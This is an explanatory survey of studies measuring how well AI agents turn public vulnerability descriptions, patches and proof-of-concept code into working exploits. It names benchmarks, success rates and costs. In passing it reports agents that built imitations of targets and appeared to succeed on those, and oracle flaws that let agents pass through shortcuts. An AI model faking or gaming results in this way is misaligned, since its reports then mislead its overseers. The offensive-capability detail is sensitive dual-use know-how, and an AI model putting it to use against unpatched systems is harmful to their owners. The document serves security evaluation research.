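# AI agents that find and use public exploit code and vulnerability details

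## Vulnerabilities, public disclosure and agents that search the web

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets someone read a system's data, change it or stop the system from working. Vendors fix these flaws and announce the fixes in public notices. Security researchers then publish their own explanations, often with code that demonstrates the flaw, and other people build that code into ready-made testing tools. Administrators use this material to protect their systems, but attackers also use it to break into systems that nobody has updated yet.

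AI agents with web search can also read public exploit code and vulnerability details. These agents are language models that issue queries, open pages and operate software over many steps. It is uncertain how much the public material adds to what they can do, and whether search leads a model to help with an exploit that it would decline to write unaided. According to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), Google's threat analysts think attackers may already use AI to compare product versions and to read patches, announcements and demonstration code, so that they can attack known flaws sooner. This is a conjecture from trends, and testing it takes several kinds of evidence.

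### One vulnerability, from discovery to attack

BeyondTrust sells software that lets a company's IT staff control computers remotely. In late 2024, attackers linked to China used a flaw in it, CVE-2024-12356, to breach the US Treasury, according to Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability* (2026). Hive Pro (2026) dates the discovery of a second flaw, CVE-2026-1731, to 31 January 2026. The second flaw let anyone who could reach the server run commands on it without logging in.

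AI agents belonging to the security company Hacktron found the flaw. Jaiswal and Pedhapati, in *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust*, write that the agents used variant analysis, which means looking for flaws similar to known ones. Hacktron reported the flaw privately, BeyondTrust confirmed it the same day, and by 2 February the vendor had patched its cloud customers' systems. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the vendor gets a fixed period to prepare a patch before the details are published. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes it as the de facto practice today.

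CERT/CC is a centre that has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Attackers can exploit a flaw between the last two phases, because the public learns of it before every owner has installed the fix. According to its *Publication Decision*, CERT/CC keeps a flaw secret for 45 days by default, but publishes earlier if attacks begin or details leak. The BeyondTrust flaw went from discovery to public notice in six days.

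An identifier, an advisory and a patch became public together on 6 February. The patch was for customers who run the software on their own machines.

The identifier is a CVE number, a serial number that lets everyone confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises organisations, many of them vendors, to assign these numbers. These organisations may reserve a number before they publish anything about the flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, they must publish a record within 72 hours of making a number public. The record must name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw, if known. The National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score (*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, 2024). A record can satisfy the CNA rules without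 including instructions for an attack.

Owners use an advisory to find out whether they are affected and what to do. The notice that BeyondTrust (2026) posted to its user community describes the flaw in two sentences, as a critical weakness that could let someone run operating-system commands by sending crafted requests, without logging in. Government agencies repeat such notices to their own audiences. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting BeyondTrust* (2026) refers to one that the agency issued on 9 February. The CVE Program's rules also require vendors that assign CVE numbers to post their vulnerability information where anyone can read it without registering, which makes it available to administrators and to any software that can fetch a web page.

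The patch that removes the flaw also reveals it to a skilled reader. As Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains, anyone can compare the new version of a program with the old one, and the lines that differ tend to show what the vendor repaired. Once the patch was out, the flaw was an n-day (some papers say one-day), a vulnerability already disclosed but still open on machines without the update. Hacktron's founders counted about 8,500 BeyondTrust installations on customers' own premises that would stay open until somebody patched them. A zero-day, by contrast, is a flaw that the vendor does not know about, as the Treasury flaw was when attackers first used it. Some AI benchmarks use "zero-day" more loosely, for a known flaw whose description the experimenters withhold from the agent.

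Jaiswal and Pedhapati withheld the technical details to give customers time, but warned that exploitation was straightforward. On 10 February the security company Rapid7 published a full technical analysis with a proof of concept (PoC). A PoC is code or input that shows a vulnerability can be triggered, often by no more than a crash. A working exploit also gives the attacker something, such as the ability to run commands or higher privileges. The work needed to turn a PoC into an exploit depends on the flaw. Turning a memory error that crashes a program into control of the machine can take an expert a long time, but exploiting a flaw that passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command takes little more work.

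Defenders also want this code so they can check that a patch works, write rules that detect attacks, and decide what to fix first. NHS Digital (2026), which warns British health organisations, raised its alert on the BeyondTrust flaw to High on 11 February because a proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit had appeared, and recorded real attacks a day later. People disagree about whether researchers should publish such code so soon, or at all.

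The last stage is a module in a packaged tool. Volunteers and security companies write small scripts for scanners such as Nuclei, or modules for the attack framework Metasploit, so that a tester can run the same check against thousands of machines without understanding the flaw. Attackers can use them the same way. In Help Net Security's *Hackers probe, exploit newly patched BeyondTrust RCE flaw (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026), the monitoring company Defused Cyber reports that every exploit it had seen so far relied on the Nuclei script. CERT/CC's three-step scale for defenders (no exploit, public PoC, active attacks) puts a Metasploit module and an ordinary PoC on the same step. Experiments with AI agents need a finer scale, because an agent with only a crashing input has far more left to do than one with a finished module.

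Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups do so within seven. The time from disclosure to the first observed attack is called the time to exploit. The fourth day was 10 February, the day of Rapid7's publication, so the first group could have worked out its own exploit from the patch or copied one. Google observed attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 up to August.

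### How a search agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that offers the model a list of tools, such as a search engine, a browser and a command line. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A search agent repeats this cycle of querying, reading and acting until it reaches its goal or runs out of steps. If an attempt fails, the model reads the error message and may write a new query in response.

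An agent that exploits known vulnerabilities can be simple. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, built one in 91 lines of code, with web search, a browser, a terminal, a file editor and a code interpreter. Running on GPT-4, it exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions and 7% without them. In an average run, the model produced about 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) but took in about 347,000, because web pages and terminal logs are long.

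An agent that finds the right page still has to use what it finds. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 flaws in the built-in software of internet-connected devices, giving them only the CVE number for each. The agent had to identify the product, obtain the right version of the software, unpack it, locate the faulty component, get it running and trigger the flaw. He, Wu and colleagues chose flaws with ample public documentation, including advisories, blog posts and PoCs. Even so, only 8 of 150 pairings of a flaw with a model (5.3%) ended in a real reproduction. In 45.3% of runs, the agent built an imitation of the target and worked on that instead.

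Much of the difficulty lay in obtaining and running software made for unusual hardware. An attacker who can already reach a live device may not need to do this work, so the 5.3% is a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed. It does show that getting a result from a published exploit can take a lot of work. It also shows why a benchmark needs a trustworthy oracle, the automatic check of whether an exploit worked, because a crash in an imitation of a product does not show that the exploit works on the real one.

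### Recall, retrieval and derivation

A model can recall an exploit from its training data, find one on the web, or develop one itself. To develop one, it can study the program's code or a patch, or start from a short description of the flaw and try repeatedly to trigger it.

In the BeyondTrust case, the dates help to show whether an agent recalled, retrieved or derived an exploit. A model whose training data ended in 2025 could not have recalled anything about CVE-2026-1731. Between 6 and 10 February, an agent using such a model could have found the advisory and perhaps the patch, but it would have had to derive an exploit because Rapid7 had not yet published its PoC. From 10 February, it could have retrieved that PoC. A model trained on data from later in 2026 might reproduce Rapid7's code without web access.

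Experimenters can never fully separate what an agent works out for itself from what it remembers or looks up. GreyNoise, a company that tracks scanning across the internet, considers the 2026 flaw effectively a variant of the one behind the Treasury breach, so a model might recall the older flaw and work out the newer one from it. Experimenters therefore combine several controls. They can choose flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends, as 11 of the 15 in Fang and colleagues' set were. They can also disconnect the web, withhold the source code, or inspect the log of pages the agent opened.

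Different measures work against each way an agent can obtain an exploit. If agents mostly retrieve exploits, removing a proof of concept (PoC) from the web or delaying its release would make them less capable. Neither step would affect a model that has already memorised the code. If an agent can derive an exploit from the patch, the vendor can prevent this only by no longer releasing patches.

### Ability and willingness

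A model can fail an exploitation test because it lacks the ability or because it is unwilling, since developers train models to decline some requests for attack code. Search may affect both ability and willingness. A model can find knowledge it lacks on a web page. If it has the knowledge but declines to give it, it may respond differently when its search results include somebody else's exploit, because the task is now to summarise or run an attack rather than write one. It may equally decline as before.

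Measuring ability and measuring willingness require different experiments. To measure ability, researchers choose tasks that the model accepts, usually attacks on test machines with explicit permission, then vary the information it receives and count working exploits. To measure willingness, they make the same request with search on and off and count refusals. They also have to check that the model could have done the task, because refusing a task it could not do is little evidence of safety. Fang and colleagues counted successes and costs but not refusals, so the gap between their two figures does not measure willingness.

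### Two kinds of uplift

"Uplift" means a rise in success, and its size depends on the starting point. Two definitions are easy to confuse:

- Uplift from retrieval = the agent's success rate with public material − the same agent's success rate without it.
- Uplift over a search engine = people's success rate with a search engine and AI − the success rate of comparable people with a search engine alone.

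Fang and colleagues draw a related line between autonomous agents and what they call the "human uplift" setting, in which a chatbot assists a person. An invented example shows why the comparison group matters. Suppose that researchers prepare 100 known vulnerabilities on test machines and obtain these results:

| Who attempts the tasks | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Agent without web access | 20 |
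| The same agent with web access | 50 |
| People with neither a search engine nor AI | 5 |
| People with a search engine | 45 |
| People with a search engine and the agent | 55 |

Uplift from retrieval is 50 − 20, or 30 percentage points. Uplift over a search engine is 55 − 45, or 10 points. If the researchers had compared the last group with people who had nothing, they would have reported an uplift of 50 points, 40 of which come from the search engine alone.

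How much an agent gains from web access doesn't predict how much it helps a user, or vice versa. A model that had memorised every public exploit would gain nothing from retrieval but might help a beginner a great deal. An agent that relied entirely on the web might gain 30 points from it and still be of little use to someone who could have found and applied the same pages.

The agent's rise from 20 to 50 could come from greater skill or from greater willingness to attempt tasks. Suppose that without the web it declined 60 tasks and solved half of the 40 it attempted, and that with the web it declined none and again solved half. The totals would still be 20 and 50. If the declined tasks were no harder than the others, the whole 30-point gain would come from willingness.

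Experiments that control what an agent receives can isolate the value of a description, a patch or a PoC, but they cannot show whether the agent would have found the item by itself. Letting agents search for themselves tests this, but the results can be ambiguous. An agent may succeed by recalling the item rather than finding it, and a failure may come from the search, the set-up or the exploit. Refusal tests measure which requests a model complies with, so its capabilities must be tested separately. Only trials with people measure uplift over a search engine, and their results apply to participants with a particular level of skill and amount of time. Records of real attacks show that someone succeeded outside a laboratory. They seldom show which pages or which model the attacker relied on, and they include no comparable attacker who worked without AI.

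## Experiments that give the agent a vulnerability description

When a CVE number is published, the public often has only a short description of the flaw. To measure how much that description helps, researchers test the same agent on the same flaws with and without it. In April 2024, Fang and colleagues reported success rates of 87% with the description and 7% without it. Later teams found much smaller gains, between about 2 and 18 percentage points. The results differ partly because the teams chose different flaws, allowed different numbers of attempts and defined success differently.

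### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

Fang and colleagues took 14 flaws from the CVE database and one from an academic study of attacks on online shops. Most were in web applications, and eight were rated high or critical in severity. The team had to rebuild each vulnerable system, so it used only open-source software and dropped any flaw it could not reproduce, sometimes because the CVE description was too vague. The remaining descriptions were therefore probably more useful than average.

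The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts, but a single attempt succeeded only 40% of the time on average. The researchers checked the results by hand. One of the two failures was on a site whose menus the agent could not operate. The other was on a flaw whose detailed description was in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

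GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws, even with the description. Two open-source testing tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, but this comparison is weak because the tools could not run on several of the flaws.

Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws. It identified the right vulnerability in a third of cases but exploited only one of them. It tended to pick one type of attack and try variations on it without going back to consider other types. It also stopped after about 21 actions on average, compared with 24 when it had the description, even though finding and exploiting a flaw is harder than only exploiting it. Fang and colleagues suspected that the model was running out of space in its context window and thought that better planning would help. Some of the gap between the 7% success rate without the description and the 87% rate with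 it may therefore come from a poor search strategy, which a better agent could improve without any description.

Memorization does not explain the result, because GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023 and the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after that date. It also exploited all four older ones. Web search is harder to rule out, since a description contains the product's name and the type of flaw, which are enough for the agent to write a query. Fang and colleagues note that many vulnerability disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, which implies that some include them. Their results do not separate flaws with a public exploit from flaws without one, so the 87% success rate reflects both the description and anything it helped the agent find.

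The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 96% for 13 successes out of 15, and about 1% to 30% for one success out of 15. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its size is uncertain. The 15 flaws were also not a random sample of any larger set.

Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment from the paper alone, because OpenAI asked Fang and colleagues not to publish their agent's prompt. They offered to share it on request and defended the omission by saying that many papers in the field withhold such details. But they suspected that the prompt was the main reason their agent did better than another team's agent from about the same time.

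The researchers estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. The cost was low partly because they had already set up the vulnerable systems.

### CVE-Bench and its two conditions

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test from a group that included three of the four researchers behind the 2024 paper. It covers 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications. All the flaws appeared between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and were rated critical, with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The team spent between 5 and 24 hours setting up each application and writing a reference exploit for it.

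The agent received the application's address and a list of eight acceptable results, such as making the site unavailable, reading protected files or logging in as the administrator. A program checked whether it had achieved any of them. The agent got nothing more in the condition that Zhu and colleagues loosely call "zero-day". In their "one-day" condition, it also got the vulnerability's description from the National Vulnerability Database.

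These descriptions are brief. One of the 40 flaws is in Tutor LMS, a plugin that runs online courses on WordPress sites. The flaw's description gives the affected versions and explains that several functions lack a permission check, which lets someone without an account change or delete data. It does not identify the page where the check is missing, so the researchers had to find that page from the patch before they could write their own exploit.

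With GPT-4o and five attempts at each flaw, the best agents exploited 13% of the 40 flaws without the description (about 5) and 25% with it (about 10). Zhu and colleagues report these figures in their results and conclusion, but in their introduction they give 13% as the best score *with* the description. They also write that AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, had the highest five-attempt score of all and did better without the description than with it, which is hard to reconcile with a top score of 25% with the description. The apparent doubling is therefore unreliable evidence of how much a description helps.

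The scoring may explain AutoGPT's result. An agent passed if it achieved any of the eight results, even through a flaw other than the one in the CVE. Zhu and colleagues found in AutoGPT's logs that it sometimes came across an easier weakness by itself. In a payroll application, for instance, it got in through the login form, although the CVE concerned a different page. A description of the CVE could lead an agent away from these easier weaknesses.

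### Errors in the scoring

CVE-Bench's oracle also counted some failed attacks as successes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found the errors while testing a checklist for benchmark designers. Several of them also worked on the CVE-Bench paper.

One error involved a database attack in which the attacker makes the database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The oracle passed the agent if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not carried it out. According to the audit, this inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points, or 13 of the 40 flaws.

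The other error affected tasks in which the agent had to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server. The oracle checked only whether something had contacted that server. The agent was on the same network, so it could contact the server directly without attacking the application. Success rates fell by 10% when the researchers blocked this shortcut.

These amounts can't simply be subtracted from CVE-Bench's original scores of 13% and 25%. The highest original score was 25%, so a 32.5-point error must have been measured on different results. Zhu and colleagues describe the audit as part of the benchmark's development, and they may have tested other agents or another version. The shortcut to the forbidden server would probably have made the description look less useful than it was, because an agent could use the shortcut without knowing anything about the flaw.

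### One attempt or sixteen

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on version 2.1 of CVE-Bench. The researchers mainly studied an agent that revises itself after failures, but for comparison they ran a simple, unchanging agent 16 times on each of the 40 flaws, with and without the description, using four openly available models. In the table below, the columns for one attempt give the average success rate of a single run, and those for 16 attempts give the percentage of flaws that the agent exploited at least once.

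| Model | One attempt, no description | One attempt, description | 16 attempts, no description | 16 attempts, description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 27.5 |

The description added 2.1 to 7.8 points on a single attempt and 12.5 to 17.5 points over 16 attempts. Comparing only single-attempt results would therefore make the description look almost useless for three of the four models.

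The description helped Qwen3-235B more over many attempts than in a single one. Without the description, it solved six flaws in total and an average of 5.9 per run, so nearly every run solved the same six. With the description, an average run solved fewer than seven flaws, but the 16 runs together solved 11. The description gave the agent a chance at flaws it would otherwise have missed every time, although any one attempt at them was still likely to fail. How much this helps a real attacker depends on how many attempts they can make before someone notices.

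Learning from failure can partly replace the description. CyberEvolver reads the log of each failed run, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the agent's instructions and notes before trying again, for up to 16 runs per flaw. Without the description, it solved between 25.0% and 37.5% of the flaws, about as many as the simple agent solved with it. When given the description, CyberEvolver gained 7.5 points with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5, 12.5 points with MiniMax-M2.5 and nothing with Qwen3-235B.

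These comparisons are more consistent than the original ones, but they use the same 40 vulnerabilities. If version 2.1 kept either of the scoring errors, the success rates would be too high in both conditions.

### CyberGym and its four levels of information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a far larger set, 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs, had found all of them. The flaws are memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and the typical program has nearly 400,000 lines of code.

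In CyberGym, the agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. Checking that the patched version doesn't crash confirms that the agent triggered the intended flaw and not some other bug. The input is a proof of concept (PoC), not a working exploit, so CyberGym's success rates don't measure how often an agent can carry out a successful attack.

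The benchmark has four levels of information, each of which adds to the one before. Wang and colleagues compared them using GPT-4.1:

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | The program's source code | 3.5% | |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | 9.4% | 5.9 |
| 2 | Also a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed | 13.1% | 3.7 |
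| 3 | Also the patch and the patched source code | 17.1% | 4.0 |

The description made the largest difference, nearly tripling the success rate. The stack trace is less like public information because the researchers produced it by running a PoC they already had. Since the agent at level 3 had both the trace and the patch, the results do not show how much a patch would help an agent that had only the description.

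CyberGym's descriptions are short, with a median length of 24 words, but they are probably more informative than those in ordinary CVE records. CyberGym used GPT-4.1 to write them from the notes developers attached to their patches, and excluded flaws whose notes gave too little detail about the location or cause. An agent with a typical CVE record might gain less than one with a CyberGym description.

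CyberGym's scoring also tends to make the description look more useful than it does in CVE-Bench. At level 0, the agent can look for any flaw, but it gets credit only for the one the researchers have in mind. In CVE-Bench, an agent that breaks in through a different flaw still passes. A description therefore helps an agent in CyberGym partly by telling it which flaw counts.

The gain was smaller for recent flaws. Of the 142 disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced five without a description and eight with one, a gain of 2.1 percentage points compared with 5.9. Descriptions of older flaws may have helped the model recall something from its training, but a difference of three flaws could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between older and newer flaws for any of the four models they checked.

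How much a model reasons can matter as much as the information it receives. On a sample of 300 vulnerabilities, each given with its description, GPT-5 solved 7.7% when set to reason as little as possible and 22.0% when set to reason at length. This 14.3-point gain is slightly larger than the 13.6 points GPT-4.1 gained from the description, stack trace and patch together.

According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM now report CyberGym results in the documentation for new models. Scores from 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do. The comparison of the four levels also used only GPT-4.1, and a stronger model might gain more or less from the same description.

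### Rebuilding exploits from CVE entries

In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a system all the information linked to a CVE, then removed parts of that information to see which parts the system needed.

The CVE-GENIE system starts with a CVE number and collects the description, the source code, any patch and any advisory or PoC that the entry links to. Separate agents then install the vulnerable version, write a script that triggers the flaw and write a test to confirm that the script works. Other agents read the logs and reject work that looks faked. This check was necessary because models sometimes built an imitation of the product when an installation failed, as agents did in ReproBench.

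CVE-GENIE succeeded with 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. The models' training data ended before any of these flaws became public. Of the 428 successes, 231 had no published PoC, so the system had to work out how to trigger the flaw from the other material. As in CyberGym, triggering a flaw sometimes meant only crashing a program.

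To test how much each kind of information mattered, Ullah and colleagues chose 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE could reproduce reliably with the full entry. They allowed up to three runs under each condition:

| What the system received | Flaws reproduced out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| Full entry | 15 |
| No patch | 10 |
| No advisory or PoC | 11 |
| Description only | 9 |

With only the description, the system still reproduced nine of the 15 flaws, though it had the source code and could run the vulnerable program as often as its budget allowed. The flaws were also relatively easy, because the researchers had selected them for earlier success. The result therefore doesn't estimate how often a description is enough for CVEs in general. Every condition included a description, so the test measures what the other material adds to the description but not what the description itself adds.

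The results in the three reduced conditions differ by only one or two flaws, too few to rank the patch against the advisory. Ullah and colleagues conclude that PoC code gives the strongest guidance, but the system did slightly better when the advisory and PoC were both removed than when the patch was removed.

On the same 15 flaws, the system's design mattered at least as much as the information it received. When the researchers gave CVE-GENIE the full entry but stopped its agents from revising their work after feedback, it reproduced five. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none, even when it ran on o3, the strongest model in the system.

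A more recent system, TAILOR, reuses parts of CVE-GENIE but treats web applications separately. Before it attacks a web application, it creates the user accounts, login sessions and data that the attack depends on. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TAILOR reproduced 112 of 200 flaws (56%). It reproduced 59% of the web flaws and 44% of the others.

TAILOR's 56% is slightly higher than CVE-GENIE's 51%, but the two sets differed in difficulty, and TAILOR's included 79 flaws that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. TAILOR reproduced 34 of them. It also had newer models and a larger budget, up to $10 per flaw instead of $5, so its design may not explain all of the improvement. Like CVE-GENIE, TAILOR uses patches and advisories as well as descriptions. It did somewhat better on flaws for which the National Vulnerability Database linked to a PoC (64.5%,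 against 53.1% for the rest), although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Of TAILOR's 88 failures, 52 came while it was trying to get the vulnerable software running. Once the software was running, TAILOR succeeded with 112 of 148 flaws, or 76%. As with ReproBench, the overall rate may therefore understate what such a system could do against a live target. But software that is easy to install may also be easier to attack, and an attacker would not have access to a live target's internal logs.

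### What a description leaves out

An agent can usually learn from a description which part of a program to examine and what kind of mistake to look for. Any further detail depends on who wrote the description. For a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that processes database queries, the CVE description gives the function that fails and the type of input that makes it fail. With only that sentence, CVE-GENIE did not trigger the flaw on its first run but did on its second. The two runs together took 20 minutes and cost $4.50. When the system also had the patch, it took nine minutes and cost $0.67, because the developers had included a test that closely resembled the published PoC.

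Memory errors usually leave the agent with more to work out. In one CyberGym task, the description named a faulty function in an image-processing program and the check it lacked. The agent searched the source code for the function, studied how the program read that type of image and found a sample file to copy. Its first image did not crash the program, so it changed the file and tried again, and the program crashed.

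That task needed only a very small file. Longer inputs are harder to produce because a program that requires one usually does more checking and processing before it reaches the faulty code, and a description seldom explains how to get through those steps. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.5% of the flaws whose reference PoC was shorter than 10 bytes. For PoCs of 100 bytes or more, which make up about two-thirds of the benchmark, its success rate was at most 6.4% in every size group that Wang and colleagues reported.

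## Experiments that give the agent a patch or a published proof of concept

A patch and a PoC both give an agent more information than a short description does. The patch contains the exact lines that the developers changed, and the PoC already reaches the flaw. Agents given either one have produced many crashes and fewer working exploits. Few research teams also ran the same agent on the same flaws without the patch or PoC, so most results measure what an agent can do with that material, not how much it helped.

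### Why a fix reveals the flaw

A patch shows what the developers fixed and often what kind of mistake they had made. If they added a check on the length of an input, the old version probably accepted inputs that were too long, and an attacker can look for inputs that trigger that mistake. The patched version then serves as a test, as in CyberGym, because the right input should crash the old version but not the patched one.

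Comparing versions is easiest for open-source software, whose developers publish each change as text, usually with a short note called a commit message. Microsoft and other vendors of closed software release only compiled programs, which people can't read directly. An attacker has to match the functions in the old and new files and run both versions through a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code without the original names and comments.

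Fixes for open-source software often appear before any advisory. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compared the dates of fixes and public records for 26,803 CVEs. Developers had committed 97.1% of the fixes before the CVE was published, with a median gap of 18 days. The sample covers only CVE records that link to a patch on GitHub, less than a tenth of the total. The fix dates show when developers recorded each change, which outsiders may not have been able to read until later.

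Even with a patch, an agent may have to work out much of the exploit itself. Tran and colleagues give the example of dirty-json, a JavaScript package that reads badly formatted data. Certain inputs could slow it to a halt. The developers' patch changed one line, and their commit message named the type of flaw. PoCGen, an earlier system for writing exploits, identified the flaw from this but could not trigger it. The input had to be long enough and follow a particular pattern, and the program needed a helper function to process it. PoCGen kept losing one of these elements while it corrected another. PoCEvolve, which reviews its failed attempts and rewrites its own instructions, eventually combined all three.

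Patches can also mislead agents. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked for code that would crash the unpatched version. They examined 13 flaws that no agent had triggered and found that the agents had misunderstood the cause of eight. In one case, the agents spent their time on the kind of object in the kernel's network code that the patch and its message described, but the memory damage occurred in a related object that neither mentioned.

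### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well its Claude models turn patches into exploits. The researchers used 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. They ran each model three times on each flaw and counted crashes and working exploits separately.

The Firefox patches all fixed flaws in SpiderMonkey, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. The agent received the changed lines, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. It had no internet access. Xiao and colleagues removed the developers' own test for the flaw, which might have given away the answer, and withheld the advisory and the original bug report.

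Windows is closed-source, so the agent worked from compiled files, a decompiled copy of the vulnerable version and a list of the functions that had changed. It also had Microsoft's public advisory and a live machine running the vulnerable version. Each of the 21 flaws could let someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges.

In the first stage, the agent had to crash the program. In the second, it had to take control. On Firefox, this meant reading a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach. On Windows, it meant moving from an ordinary account to SYSTEM, which has full control of the machine. The two strongest models achieved the following:

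| Result | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firefox, crash (out of 18) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox, working exploit (out of 18) | 8 | 2 |
| Windows, crash (out of 21) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows, working exploit (out of 21) | 8 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, crashed Firefox with only two of the patches. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit, and only Mythos Preview produced one for Windows.

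The two models in the table had similar results on crashes but very different results on exploits, a difference that a benchmark counting only crashes, as CyberGym does, would have missed. To get from a crash to control, the agent must turn the flaw into a way of reading and changing memory, then use that to get past the defences that browsers and operating systems have against such attacks. Opus 4.8 got partway through this process on Windows in several runs but never finished it.

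Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight Firefox exploits in roughly 12 hours. Its first Windows crash took 31 minutes. These times are the fastest of three runs for each flaw, so a typical run would be slower or might fail. The 18 Firefox crashes cost about $2,200 in model usage fees, or $122 each, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the first Firefox stage 50 times, Mythos Preview crashed seven of the 18 targets on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

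These speeds matter because owners take time to install updates. For the Firefox patches, the median time between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days. The researchers calculate that Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit 18 days before Firefox 148 came out with the fix. This is a projection, because they tested only flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. For Windows, they note that Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices and does not force a restart until day 11.

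Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploitable, and Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of them. A crash doesn't contradict such a rating, since many crashes can't be turned into exploits. But the model also built a full exploit for a flaw rated "unlikely".

Anthropic designed the tests, ran them on its own models and used language models to help grade the results. Mechanical checks, such as whether the agent had read the secret, reduce the chance of counting a false success. The researchers turned off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results.

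Xiao and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that a lone operator without specialised expertise could turn a month's patches into working exploits in one afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each set. The Firefox exploits took 12 hours, and the Windows ones cost far more than a few thousand dollars. Specialists had prepared the test machines and tools, and no beginner took part. The Firefox test also used SpiderMonkey alone, and someone attacking the whole browser would have to get past further defences.

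The models are unlikely to have produced the Windows results from memory, because all 21 flaws date from after the models' training cutoff. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes both sets of flaws as later than the cutoff, but Xiao and colleagues make that claim only for the Windows set.

The study did not test the agent without the patch. Mythos Preview can also find unknown flaws, so it might have succeeded in some cases without one. The eight exploits in each set show what the model can do after a vendor publishes a fix, but not how many of the exploits depended on the fix.

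### Starting from a crash

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a PoC that only triggers a flaw into a working exploit. The team includes employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and some researchers who also worked on CyberGym. The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary open-source programs, 185 from Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel.

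Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. It could download standard software packages but could not search the web. It had one attempt of up to two hours. To succeed, it had to run code with privileges it should not have had and use them to read a secret. Another AI agent then reviewed the log to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

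In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off several standard defences, such as the random placement of a program's data in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on:

| Model | Exploits of the intended flaw (out of 898) | Exploits of any flaw | Intended-flaw exploits with defences on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
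| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

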